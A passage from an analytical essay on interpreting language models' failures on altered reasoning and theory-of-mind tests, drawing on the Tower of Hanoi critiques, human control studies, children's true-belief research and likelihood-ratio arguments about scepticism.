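| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0% |

A model with 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for 13 disks, but it has ample room for eight. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. It assumed that the models had to write out the whole list again at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't, and the corrected version withdraws the calculation and acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit. (The reference list also gives the wrong catalogue number for the Apple paper. The number belongs to DeepSeek's paper on R1.)

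The corrected version argues instead that the models chose to stop early. Lawsen cites a post on Twitter in which a model broke off its list of moves to avoid making the answer too long. That would be a fault in the scoring, because the program would count a sensible decision as a failure to reason. Early stopping may explain some of the failures on the longest puzzles. But it wouldn't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues report with eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

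Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and says he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The result is plausible because the method is a standard programming exercise, but for the same reason it is little evidence of whether the models can work out a plan. It is also consistent with the original finding, because Shojaee and colleagues had already given models the method and found that they still couldn't carry it out over hundreds of moves.

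Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks, asked for only the next few moves, and then started a new prompt from the resulting position. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Although they ran only ten trials for each number of disks, a limit on output length is a poor explanation for these failures.

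Their method does add a demand. A model that writes the whole list of moves can follow the pattern from the beginning, but a model given only a half-finished puzzle has to work out which stage of the solution it has reached. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks, and in most runs they moved disks back and forth legally without making progress. Dividing up the puzzle may therefore have introduced a new difficulty while removing another.

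### A collapse without a sudden change

Accuracy can fall sharply without a sharp fall in ability. Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required, and one wrong move ruins the solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which is what we would expect if it got one move in 150 wrong. At the same error rate, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle 3% of the time, and nine disks is where Shojaee and colleagues say its accuracy collapsed.

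Shojaee and colleagues considered a version of this objection. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a longer answer has more chances of an unlucky pick. When the researchers made R1 always choose the most probable token, it did slightly worse and collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but not an accumulation of small mistakes, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

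Two other results are better evidence against a steady error rate per move. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, although it would have been following the same method. In River Crossing, it failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper, but the models still began to fail at seven or eight disks. The failure to carry out a long procedure without a mistake is therefore robust. Whether it is a failure of reasoning depends on whether accuracy over hundreds of moves is part of the target ability or an auxiliary demand. Shojaee and colleagues think such accuracy is part of the ability, and they compare letting a model use a computer program to letting a student use software in an exam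 on integration. But a student who understood integration and made one slip in 255 lines would normally get most of the marks.

### Items with no right answer

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people for every puzzle with four or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that nobody can get more than five pairs across in that boat without breaking the rules. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt at them as a failure.

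Lawsen adds that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model doing so. In any case, no answer could have passed, so the scores on these puzzles are not evidence about the models.

The revised paper leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the puzzle's "dynamics", since the larger puzzles need a boat for four. They argue that the main finding stands because most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in a boat for two.

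That failure seems to be specific to the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably got 100 pairs across.

The success with 100 pairs took hardly any planning, because the boat held four. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with his own agent throughout, so the solver can ignore the safety rule and repeat the same two trips until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. With a boat for three, two pairs don't fit, and the solver has to split them up without leaving an actor with the wrong agent. The 100-pair result is better evidence about output length, because a model that can list 197 trips correctly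 isn't failing at 11 moves for lack of room.

Blocks World had a milder fault. Lawsen quotes the original instructions as asking for the minimum sequence of moves, but the program accepted any sequence that worked. The minimum sequence is much harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions may have been working on a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer includes the word "minimum".

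Tests can also reject correct answers to a sound question. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test is probably lower.

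Researchers can catch an impossible puzzle by trying to solve it, by hand or with a program, before they give it to a model. Mirzadeh and colleagues used an easier check for their arithmetic problems, manually reviewing again any problem that fewer than two models answered correctly. This would catch an unsolvable problem, but not one whose answer key contains a mistake that models also tend to make.

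## How people do on the same variants

A researcher who has solved a puzzle knows that it has a solution, but she doesn't know whether other people would find it. Some items are sound and have one right answer, yet most people who have the target ability fail them. To find out whether a variant is like this, she needs a human control, which is a test of people on the same variants under comparable conditions.

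Giving people the same variants helps test the first two premises of the critics' argument. The first is that a system passes every task that requires only abilities it has, and the second is that the variant is such a task. Adults have theory of mind if anything does, so if they often fail a variant, at least one of these premises is false for them. A critic then needs a special reason to think that both are true for a model.

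The critics of the letter-string claim did test people, but Ullman only assumed that anyone with theory of mind would pass his variants.

### People and the transparent box

James Strachan and colleagues checked this assumption in a control study for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They used three unexpected transfer stories, about John's cat, Lucy's carton of orange juice and chocolate biscuits that Grace's grandmother moves. They wrote each story in a standard form and four altered forms based on Ullman's, for a total of 15 versions.

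In November 2023, 757 native English speakers each read one story online and answered one question, such as "Where will he look for the cat?" About 50 people read each story. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B responded to each story 15 times, each time in a new chat.

| What changed | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The containers are transparent | Failed | Failed | Failed |
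| The object is on the containers instead of in them | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The mover tells the character about the plan to move the object | Did better | Failed | Failed |
| The question is about the mover | Did better | Not listed among their failures | Passed consistently |

People tended to say that John would look for the cat where he had left it, even when it was in plain view somewhere else. Strachan and colleagues report the scores in a chart and in words, without percentages, so "failed" indicates the direction of the result but not its size.

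Even so, the result greatly weakens some of the most striking evidence in the dispute. When Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-4, it scored 0% on transparent containers and on the change from "in" to "on", the same two alterations that people failed.

Careless reading does not explain people's errors well. A careless reader who gave the usual answer to a false-belief story would have failed all four alterations, but people did better on two of them.

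The critics' best remaining evidence from this study is the version in which the mover announces the plan. Both GPT models failed it, although people mostly seem to have understood it. But the failure may be narrower than it looks, because GPT-4 had mostly succeeded in earlier tests when someone told the character where the object now was. In Strachan and colleagues' version, as in Ullman's, Mark says only that he is going to move it, so the reader has to assume that John expects Mark to have carried out the plan.

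### Was the expected answer right?

Strachan and colleagues noticed that in the two alterations that people failed, John can find out where the cat is only after he comes back. In the other two, the character already knows where the object is before he returns, because someone has told him or because he moved it himself.

The question doesn't say which moment it is about. When John opens the door, he still thinks the cat is in the glass chest where he left it. A second later, he may see it in the plastic box. Someone who answers "the chest" may be thinking of the first moment, and if so, she has correctly attributed a false belief to John. The words "look for" also suggest that moment, because John wouldn't need to look for a cat he could already see.

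The stories contain other hints in the same direction. They all keep the sentence saying that the character doesn't know what happened while he or she was away, and in one version it comes straight after John looks around the room. That sentence can't be the whole explanation, because it also appears in the two versions on which people did better. But one of those versions states that John believed Mark, and the other that Mark moved the cat himself. The version with transparent containers doesn't mention John looking at them. Grace always gets her biscuit from the same container, so she might go there out of habit.

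The answer Ullman expected isn't the only reasonable one. Researchers could remove the ambiguity by asking, "After John has looked around the room, where does he think the cat is?" If people said "the box" and a model still said "the chest", the failure would be much better evidence against the model. None of the 15 stories used a question like this.

GPT-4 may have scored zero both times because it was answering a question about the moment of arrival, as many people apparently did. If so, the zeros don't show that it couldn't work out what people learn from what they see when they return.

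This excuse doesn't apply to the transparent bag of popcorn. Sam is already standing in front of the bag when she reads the label, so the question can't be about an earlier moment. Strachan and colleagues used no unexpected contents stories, so we can't infer from their results how people would do on that item, or on the stories about ice cream and jam that Pi and colleagues tested.

### Children who pass the hard task and fail the easy one

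Child psychologists have a similar dispute about true-belief tasks. In the usual version, a character sees someone move an object from one box to another, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Three-year-olds pass this task but fail false-belief tasks. Researchers designed it to check that children can follow the story, which they must do to answer correctly even when the character's belief is true.

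For a long time, researchers rarely gave true-belief tasks to older children because the tasks seemed too easy. When they did, they found that children began to fail these tasks after learning to pass false-belief tasks at about four. Many say the character will look in the old place, even though she watched the object move. They pass again only at around eight to ten.

William Fabricius and colleagues reach the same conclusion about young children that Ullman reached about GPT-3.5. In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, they argue that young children pass false-belief tasks by using a shortcut. The children reason that someone who can see a situation knows about it and gets things right, while someone who can't see it doesn't know and gets things wrong. When Sally doesn't see the marble being moved, this gives the correct answer without the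 child having to consider what Sally believes.

The shortcut fails when someone misses part of the story and still ends up with a true belief. *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017) describes a 2010 test of this by Fabricius and colleagues. In their story, a girl puts an object in a box and leaves. Her sister takes it out, considers two boxes, and puts it back in the original box. Three-year-olds correctly said that the girl would look there, but four- to six-year-olds tended to get it wrong.

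Fabricius and colleagues also report studies of 580 children aged four to seven. When the children explained their correct answers in false-belief tasks, they didn't mention anyone's false belief. They also failed to distinguish characters who had a false belief from characters who had no belief at all. The researchers conclude that most children don't understand beliefs until middle childhood, but add that their findings need replication.

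Kosinski's control in which Mark puts the cat back closely resembles the story about the sisters. A model using the shortcut that children supposedly use would predict that John will look in the wrong place, so GPT-4 couldn't have solved Kosinski's tasks that way.

### A question too easy to take seriously

Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues think that children fail true-belief tasks because the question is odd. People rarely ask what someone believes unless that person might be mistaken. A six-year-old who hears such an obvious question may conclude that she has missed something and that the obvious answer is wrong. A three-year-old doesn't think about why the adult is asking, so she gives the obvious answer.

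If they are right, people should do better when the question has a point. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy first gave true-belief and false-belief tasks to 171 people, from three-year-olds to adults. In the true-belief tasks, the character left and came back before the object moved, then watched it move, so the shortcut should have given the right answer. On these tasks, three-year-olds did better than chance, four- to six-year-olds did worse than chance, and ten-year-olds improved again. Adults made no mistakes.

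Another experiment, with 101 children, added a second character. An ape and a horse see a ball go into a box. The ape leaves, the horse sees the ball move to another box, and then both come back. The experimenter asks the child where each animal thinks the ball is. Four-year-olds now answered correctly for the horse, which has the true belief, about 70% of the time and six-year-olds about 84%, both clearly above chance.

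This result suggests that listing a variant's demands can't always show how hard it is. The version with two characters requires the child to remember more and to keep two people's beliefs apart, but the children found it easier than the version with one.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart and Older Children Look so Dumb ...*, then tried seven other changes.

| Experiment | What changed | Children | Did they pass the true version? |
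|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody asks a question. A helper indicates one of two boxes, and the child looks for a sticker | 75 | Yes |
| 2 | A camera replaces the character, and the question is about the photo | 31 | Yes |
| 3a | An adult who didn't see the story asks | 73 | No |
| 3b | A puppet that often asks silly questions asks | 34 | No |
| 3c | A puppet that was asleep during the story asks | 19 | No |
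| 4 | The same character has a true belief at one point and a false one at another | 32 | No |
| 5 | The experimenter says that some questions are easy enough for much younger children | 32 | Only if it came before the false-belief task |

The researchers argue that a real inability wouldn't disappear when someone changes how the question sounds. This is reasonable, but some of the successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In the first experiment, a child could find the sticker in the true-belief version by going wherever the helper pointed, without thinking about what the helper knew. The four-year-olds may have done this, since they did worse than chance when the helper had a false belief and pointed to the wrong box.

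The four changes that didn't help are also a problem. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suggest children may not have believed that the adult or puppet was really ignorant, but they say they can't tell from their data why some changes worked and others didn't. An explanation would be hard to refute if researchers counted every success in its favour and blamed every failure on the experiment.

Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) ran a better-controlled follow-up to the photo experiment in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks ...*. They gave 88 children aged three to six a task about a road sign whose colour indicates where a vehicle has gone. When the sign was correct, 93% of the children could say what it indicated. Only about 54% passed the true-belief task, which had the same structure and an equally obvious answer. (The true-belief task required two correct answers and the sign task only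 one, but the result was the same when the researchers counted only the first belief question.) Children therefore seem to have trouble with easy questions about what someone will do or think, not with easy questions in general.

The researchers also tested whether the children hadn't noticed that the character was watching. They asked half of the children "Did she see that?" before the main question, but this made no reliable difference.

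### Setting the two explanations against each other

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, varied the factors each side uses to explain children's failures in a single experiment with 165 children aged four to seven. In half of the stories, the character with the true belief watched the object move, left, and then came back. Fabricius expects this to cause errors because the character's view of the scene has been interrupted. In the other half, the character left and came back before watching the object move, and the experimenter reminded the child that the character had seen it. The test question for the first kind of story was "where will she look *first*?", which may suggest that her first attempt will fail. The question for the second kind omitted "first". Independently of this, half of the stories had a second character with a false belief.

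The main analysis included the 117 children who had passed an ordinary false-belief task at the start.

| | Character leaves after the move, no reminder, "look first" | Character sees the move after returning, with a reminder, "look" |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 20% correct, below chance | Above chance |
| Two characters | Above chance | Above chance |

Both sides' changes helped, so most of the table can't be used to decide between them. The important cell is the bottom left, where the story has everything that should trigger the shortcut. A child who used the shortcut would say that both characters will look in the wrong place, and would get only one of the two questions right. A child who always named the object's real location would also get only one right. The children answered both correctly more often than chance would predict.

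Fabricius has disputed this reading. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) reports that he reanalysed the data and found that children of about seven and a half scored 0.90 in that cell, while those of about four and a half scored 0.55, no better than chance. Older children who really understand beliefs could therefore have produced the whole effect.

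Rakoczy and Schidelko reply that he should have left out the children who failed the first false-belief task, since the puzzle is about children who pass it. Without them, every age group was right at least 75% of the time. This is the right comparison, but it involves very few children. If the 117 were spread evenly over four conditions and four years of age, there would be about seven in each group, and fewer among the youngest. They also concede that they hadn't clearly specified this analysis in advance, and that children might understand beliefs and still sometimes rely on the shortcut.

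*The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* reports that four-year-olds performed at chance on true-belief versions of both the transfer and the contents task, although they did well on the standard false-belief versions. The paper suggests that true-belief tasks may make unidentified demands on children's mental control, though it found no positive link with working memory.

On balance, the pragmatic explanation fits the evidence better, at least for children five and older, though four-year-olds remain a harder case. Fabricius and colleagues do infer a missing ability from a failed variant, but other psychologists have spent years testing whether the question itself caused the failure. Critics of language models therefore can't say that psychologists never make this inference or that they make it routinely.

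The same explanation could apply to models, because, as Kosinski noted, stories often mention a person's belief when it is wrong. But this would excuse only some of the failures. In Ullman's story, John has a false belief and Mark has a true one, which is the feature that helped the children, yet GPT-3.5 still got the question about Mark wrong. The adults in Strachan and colleagues' study did better on the question about the mover than on the transparent containers, so human errors do less to excuse a model's failure on it.

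### Arguments about poodles and tulips

People's reasoning also depends on details that shouldn't matter. Many people accept the argument "All dogs need water, and poodles need water, so poodles are dogs" because its conclusion is true. Replacing "poodles" with "tulips" makes the flaw obvious, even though the argument's form is exactly the same.

Psychologists call this kind of influence a content effect. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises.

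| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument accepted | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument accepted | 71% | 10% |

People accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in both columns, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but their beliefs about the conclusion interfered. Someone who compared only the two figures in the bottom row could conclude that people's logic is brittle, since they rejected most invalid arguments about one subject and accepted most about another.

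Changing the content of the problem has an even larger effect on performance in Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people get it wrong. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced the rule with one about the legal drinking age, so that the solver had to check the beer drinker and the underage person. Nearly three-quarters of their participants solved this version, and none solved the abstract one.

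If a researcher started with the drinking rule and used the letters and numbers as a variant, people's success rate would fall sharply. She could conclude that people never had the ability to test a rule, or that they have it only for familiar or social rules. Psychologists still disagree about which kind of rule helps and why.

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave problems like these to both language models and people in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). The models showed many of the same effects as people, tending to do better when the logical answer agreed with what is true or familiar. A critic who takes this as proof that models can't reason logically would have to say the same about people. She could reasonably argue instead that neither reasons by pure logic, but that wouldn't separate models from people.

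### Numbers that don't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on their arithmetic problems with irrelevant clauses, but other research shows that irrelevant numbers can mislead people too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these children, 76 worked out an answer from the numbers.

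Nobody would infer that these children couldn't add. They had learned that a school problem has an answer and that they should use its numbers to find it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect something similar of the models that subtracted the five small kiwis.

The comparison is limited because the captain's age can't be calculated, whereas the total number of kiwis can, and because the children were about eight. A model that performs like an eight-year-old on these problems may still be much worse than an adult. Evidence also suggests that ignoring irrelevant material is part of being good at word problems. In a 1999 study by Maria Chiara Passolunghi, Cesare Cornoldi and Stefania De Liberto, children who were poor at solving them remembered more of the irrelevant information than good solvers did, and less of the relevant information. Researchers would have to give the kiwi problem to adults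 and children to find out whether an irrelevant clause affects them differently from models.

### The same instructions

A human control is useful only to the extent that people and models are tested under matching conditions, as Firestone argued about image classifiers. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen found that models matched people on nested sentences once he gave them a few examples to make up for the practice people had received. He also reanalyzed the original human data and found that people may have done no better than chance at first on the hardest sentences. The published averages included their improvement during the experiment. Comparing a model's first attempt with a person's tenth can therefore make an ability seem unique to people.

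People and models sometimes need different wording to be tested under comparable conditions. A person in an experiment already knows to read the sentence and answer the question, while a model given only the sentence might continue it in any number of ways. Examples in the prompt may make the task equally clear to the model, but they can also teach it how to do the task. The fairest approach is to test both people and models with the same examples, and again without them.

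Strachan and colleagues' control meets this standard well. People and models read the same stories and answered the same question. Each person or new chat was given only one item, and nobody had practiced.

### The same wrong answer for different reasons

When people and a model both say that John will look in the glass chest, they may have reached that answer in different ways. A person may have pictured John at the door, while the model may have recognised a false-belief story and produced the usual ending. Strachan and colleagues say they can't tell whether people and models failed because they followed a familiar script or because they didn't take into account what transparency implies.

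The causes seem to differ. People did better when Mark told John about his plan, but GPT-4 did not. If it had read the stories the same way people did, it should have improved too. A question that specified the moment would be a better test. People should then recover if they had been confused about timing, but a model that was following a script might not.

The human errors weaken the models' failures as evidence against theory of mind, because a system with the ability might fail the same items, but they aren't evidence that the models have it. A critic can add that we excuse people's mistakes about John because we have seen people understand each other in many other situations, and we have no comparable record for a model. That is a reason to doubt that the model has the ability, but it is independent of the model's failure on the variant.

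Models may also do worse than people on a variant that is hard for both. If 60% of people's answers and 100% of a model's answers were wrong, calling both results failures would hide a large difference. For each story, researchers should compare how much accuracy drops from the original to the variant for people and for the model. They should also choose the comparison group carefully, because a model that does worse than attentive adults may do better than children. A claim that a model matches six-year-olds requires testing six-year-olds on the same variants.

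## How much one robust failure weighs against many successes

GPT-3.5 solved 37 of Kosinski's 40 stories and made at least one mistake on each of Ullman's eight variants. If every story counts equally, it passed 37 out of 48, or 77%, which would suggest a fairly good theory of mind. Ullman argues that such results shouldn't be averaged. He wouldn't give the machine a passing grade even if it had 20 successes and a single failure.

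Ullman gives the example of a machine that someone claims has learned to multiply, while others suspect it has only memorised a list of questions and answers. The machine gets 100 problems right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but Ullman concludes that it probably hasn't learned a general method of multiplication, because a general method would also work on larger numbers.

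### What the easy successes are worth

Getting 100 problems like 5 × 5 right does little to show whether a machine can multiply or has only memorised a table, because it would get them right either way. The problem 213 × 261 is a better test. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so a memorised table probably doesn't include that one.

Statisticians measure how well a result separates two hypotheses with the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. For a failed variant, the ratio is

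P(failure if the system uses a shortcut) ÷ P(failure if the system has the ability).

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the failure is equally probable whether the system has the ability or uses a shortcut, so it is not evidence for either. A ratio of 10 means the failure is ten times as probable if the system uses a shortcut. The ratios for independent results multiply, so 100 results with a ratio of 1 still provide no evidence when combined.

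Many successes on false-belief tests may be about as likely from a model that lacks theory of mind as from one that has it. Kosinski used new stories, so a model couldn't pass by remembering the text, but one that had learned how such stories usually end would probably still pass. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind tasks that researchers collected from earlier papers. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to say how different a task must be from familiar ones to count as new.

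Ullman's argument needs one qualification, because small differences add up. Suppose a system with theory of mind passes 98% of ordinary false-belief stories and a system using a shortcut passes 90%. One success hardly favours the ability, but 20 in a row favour it by (0.98 ÷ 0.90)²⁰, or about 5.5 to 1. That ratio holds only if the stories are independent tests. Kosinski's 40 stories follow two outlines, so a shortcut that works on one story probably works on most of the others.

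### What one failure is worth

Nobody knows how often a system with theory of mind would fail, or how often a given shortcut would, so all the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose a system with the ability gets 5% of altered items wrong and a system using a shortcut gets 90% wrong. One failure then favours the shortcut by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18 to 1. That is more than enough to outweigh the 20 successes, so Ullman is right on these numbers.

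But the ratio is this high only because a system with the ability would rarely fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the variant adds an auxiliary demand that would make such a system fail 90% of the time. Such a system's overall chance of failing is then (0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.90), or 47.5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.9.

The ratio also depends on how the critic found the failure. Suppose she tries 20 variants, none of which adds a demand, and reports only that the model failed at least one. A system that has the ability and passes each variant 95% of the time would still fail at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A system using a shortcut would almost certainly fail at least one, so the ratio is only about 1.6.

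| Evidence | Probability if the system has the ability | Probability if it uses a shortcut | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails one variant with no added demand | 5% | 90% | The shortcut, 18 to 1 |
| It fails one variant that has an even chance of adding a demand | 47.5% | 90% | The shortcut, 1.9 to 1 |
| The critic tries 20 variants and reports that it failed at least one | 64% | almost 100% | The shortcut, 1.6 to 1 |
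| The critic tries 20 variants and reports that it failed exactly one | 38% | almost 0% | The ability, overwhelmingly |

The last two rows could describe the same experiment. If a critic leaves out the 19 successes, the remaining results weakly support a shortcut, even though the complete results are overwhelming evidence against one.

Ullman says he doesn't describe every case he tried. Ordinary slips are still a poor explanation of his results, because at a slip rate of 5% he would have needed about 160 variants to find eight failures. The more serious danger is that a search for failures turns up variants with hidden demands. If two of a critic's 20 variants have such demands, and a system with the ability fails those 90% of the time and the others 5% of the time, about two-thirds of the failures she finds will come from the two flawed variants. If she then repeats each test to eliminate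 slips, almost all the remaining failures will be on flawed variants.

Defenders can mislead in the same way by searching for successes. If a system using a shortcut has a 10% chance of passing with any given prompt, and a defender tries 20 prompts, there is an 88% chance that at least one will work. A report that the model passed "with the right prompt" is therefore hardly evidence of the ability unless the defender says how many prompts failed.

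### How to make a failure count for more

Repeating a test strengthens the evidence only up to a point. If no variant adds a demand and the errors are independent, two failures favour the shortcut by 18 × 18, or 324 to 1. But if there is an even chance that this particular variant adds a demand, repeating it can't raise the ratio above 2 to 1, so even a perfectly repeatable failure can be weak evidence. Repetition can rule out a slip, but not the possibility that a system with the ability would fail this variant as reliably as one using a shortcut.

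To get past this limit, a critic needs different variants, and any demands they add should be unrelated. If each of five variants has an independent 50% chance of adding a demand, failures on all five favour the shortcut by about 24 to 1. The demands in Ullman's eight variants are not entirely unrelated. For example, in two of the cat stories John has to learn where the cat is by looking when he comes back, so one misunderstanding about looking could cause both failures.

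A hidden demand is less likely if people in a control group succeed on the variant. If their success lowers its probability from 50% to 10%, the ratio for a single failure rises from 1.9 to about 6.7. The ratio stays below 18 because a demand that is easy for people may be hard for a model. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may process the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare the model's mistakes to a limitation of perception, and people's success at spelling wouldn't reveal that limitation.

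The critic should also choose the variants before running them on the model, and report every result. To test whether the model uses a particular shortcut, she can pick cases where that shortcut would fail instead of choosing at random, as long as she doesn't pick them because she has already seen the model fail on them.

### When both hypotheses are wrong

A likelihood ratio can strongly favour one hypothesis over another even when both fit the data poorly. Suppose a critic chooses 20 variants in advance and the model fails exactly ten. On the same illustrative numbers, this result favours the shortcut over the ability by about 600 to 1, but a system using a shortcut would produce it only about six times in a million. If the model instead has a 50% chance of failing each variant, the probability of exactly ten failures is about 18%. A narrow but real ability is one explanation for a 50%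 failure rate.

The interpretation of Ullman's multiplication example also changes if we consider a third hypothesis, that the machine is like a person who knows long multiplication but has no paper. The table compares such a person with a machine that multiplies reliably and one that has memorised the products up to 10 × 10.

| | Reliable general method | General method without paper | Memorised table |
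|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 12 × 13 | Right | Usually right | Wrong |
| 213 × 261 with no written working | Right | Usually wrong | Wrong |
| 213 × 261 with written working | Right | Usually right | Wrong |

Suppose that all three hypotheses are equally probable at first, and that the chance of getting 213 × 261 wrong is 5% with a reliable method and 90% under each of the other two hypotheses. After one failure, the probability of a reliable method falls to about 3%, and the other two hypotheses have a probability of about 49% each. The failure nearly rules out reliable multiplication, but it doesn't show whether the machine has learned a method. Ullman's conclusion that the machine hasn't learned a general algorithm would be false if applied to the person without paper.

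Further tests could separate the two remaining hypotheses. A researcher could let the machine write out its working, give it products just outside the table, or look at its wrong answer. The correct answer is 55,593, so an answer of 55,493 would suggest a small slip in a real method, because a machine with only its tables would have no obvious way to get four of the five digits right. Ullman says his machine "completely fails", which may mean that it doesn't get close, but a result scored only as right or wrong wouldn't show how close it got.

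A defender can also make the hypothesis of a narrow ability fit any result by drawing the limits after seeing which items the model failed. For the fit to count as evidence, she should state the limits in advance and use them to predict results on new items. She also needs to say whether an ability with those limits should still be called by the same name. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the "specificity problem". A very demanding definition of belief might require a system to feel discomfort at contrary evidence, while a very permissive one might count a chess computer as having beliefs.

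### Starting from doubt

A likelihood ratio says how far to change one's mind, but the result also depends on where one starts:

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

The table shows how one failure changes the probability that a model uses a shortcut, if the only alternative is that it has the ability.

| Starting probability of a shortcut | After a failure with a ratio of 1.9 | After a failure with a ratio of 18 |
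|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 67% |
| 50% | 65% | 95% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

Ullman thinks researchers should start near the bottom row. He argues for a sceptical "zero-hypothesis" because people readily see minds where there are none.

The tendency to see minds too readily is a good reason to distrust an impression that a model understands people, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't. It also matters less when the evidence is a test score, because it may lead a researcher to interpret the score too generously but doesn't change how often the model answers "basket".

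Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar default for over a century. In 1894, Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what became known as Morgan's canon, which says that researchers shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His own dog learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident, though the learned behaviour might look like an understanding of latches.

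The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, distinguishes a strong reading of the canon from a weak one. On the strong reading, researchers should assume that the lower process is responsible until they have evidence that only the higher one can explain the behaviour. On the weak reading, they should stay agnostic when either process could explain it. The weak reading follows from the likelihood ratio, because a result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a ratio of 1. The strong reading, which is closer to Ullman's position, also needs a reason to start with odds against the higher process.

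Simplicity is the usual reason for preferring an explanation that doesn't credit the ability, but C. Lloyd Morgan, whose canon favours such explanations, warned that a simple explanation need not be true. It can also be unclear which explanation is simpler. If chimpanzees reason about causes as people do, their minds contain an extra process, but evolution may have needed fewer separate changes to produce both species. The same problem arises with machines. If a machine correctly multiplied hundreds of randomly chosen pairs of three-digit numbers, one general method would be a simpler explanation than a memorised answer for each of the 810,000 ordered pairs.

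Calling the sceptical hypothesis a "null" doesn't justify starting with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts on roads. To find out whether the crows drop more nuts when cars are coming, a researcher starts from the hypothesis that cars make no difference and calculates how much variation other factors would produce. No similar calculation supports starting from the hypothesis that crows don't understand cars. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, call such hypotheses "pseudo-nulls" and argue that researchers aren't justified in accepting them by default.

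Fitzpatrick acknowledges in *Against Morgan's Canon* that the canon still has a strong hold on research into animal minds despite such criticism. Dacey (2018) discusses two proposed replacements in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*. One is to choose the default case by case, and the other, evidentialism, is to use no default and go by the evidence.

Ullman has a better argument if researchers apply the canon case by case than if they treat it as a general rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests using it when researchers already have evidence that the animal has the simpler process. Nearly all vertebrates can learn by association, for example, so it makes sense to rule that out before crediting one with causal reasoning. Researchers likewise have independent evidence that language models use shortcuts, since the Winograd items contained statistical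 cues. That record justifies some doubt about a new high score. But a sceptic who cites past failures as a reason to expect a shortcut shouldn't also count them as new evidence of one.

### Starting from belief

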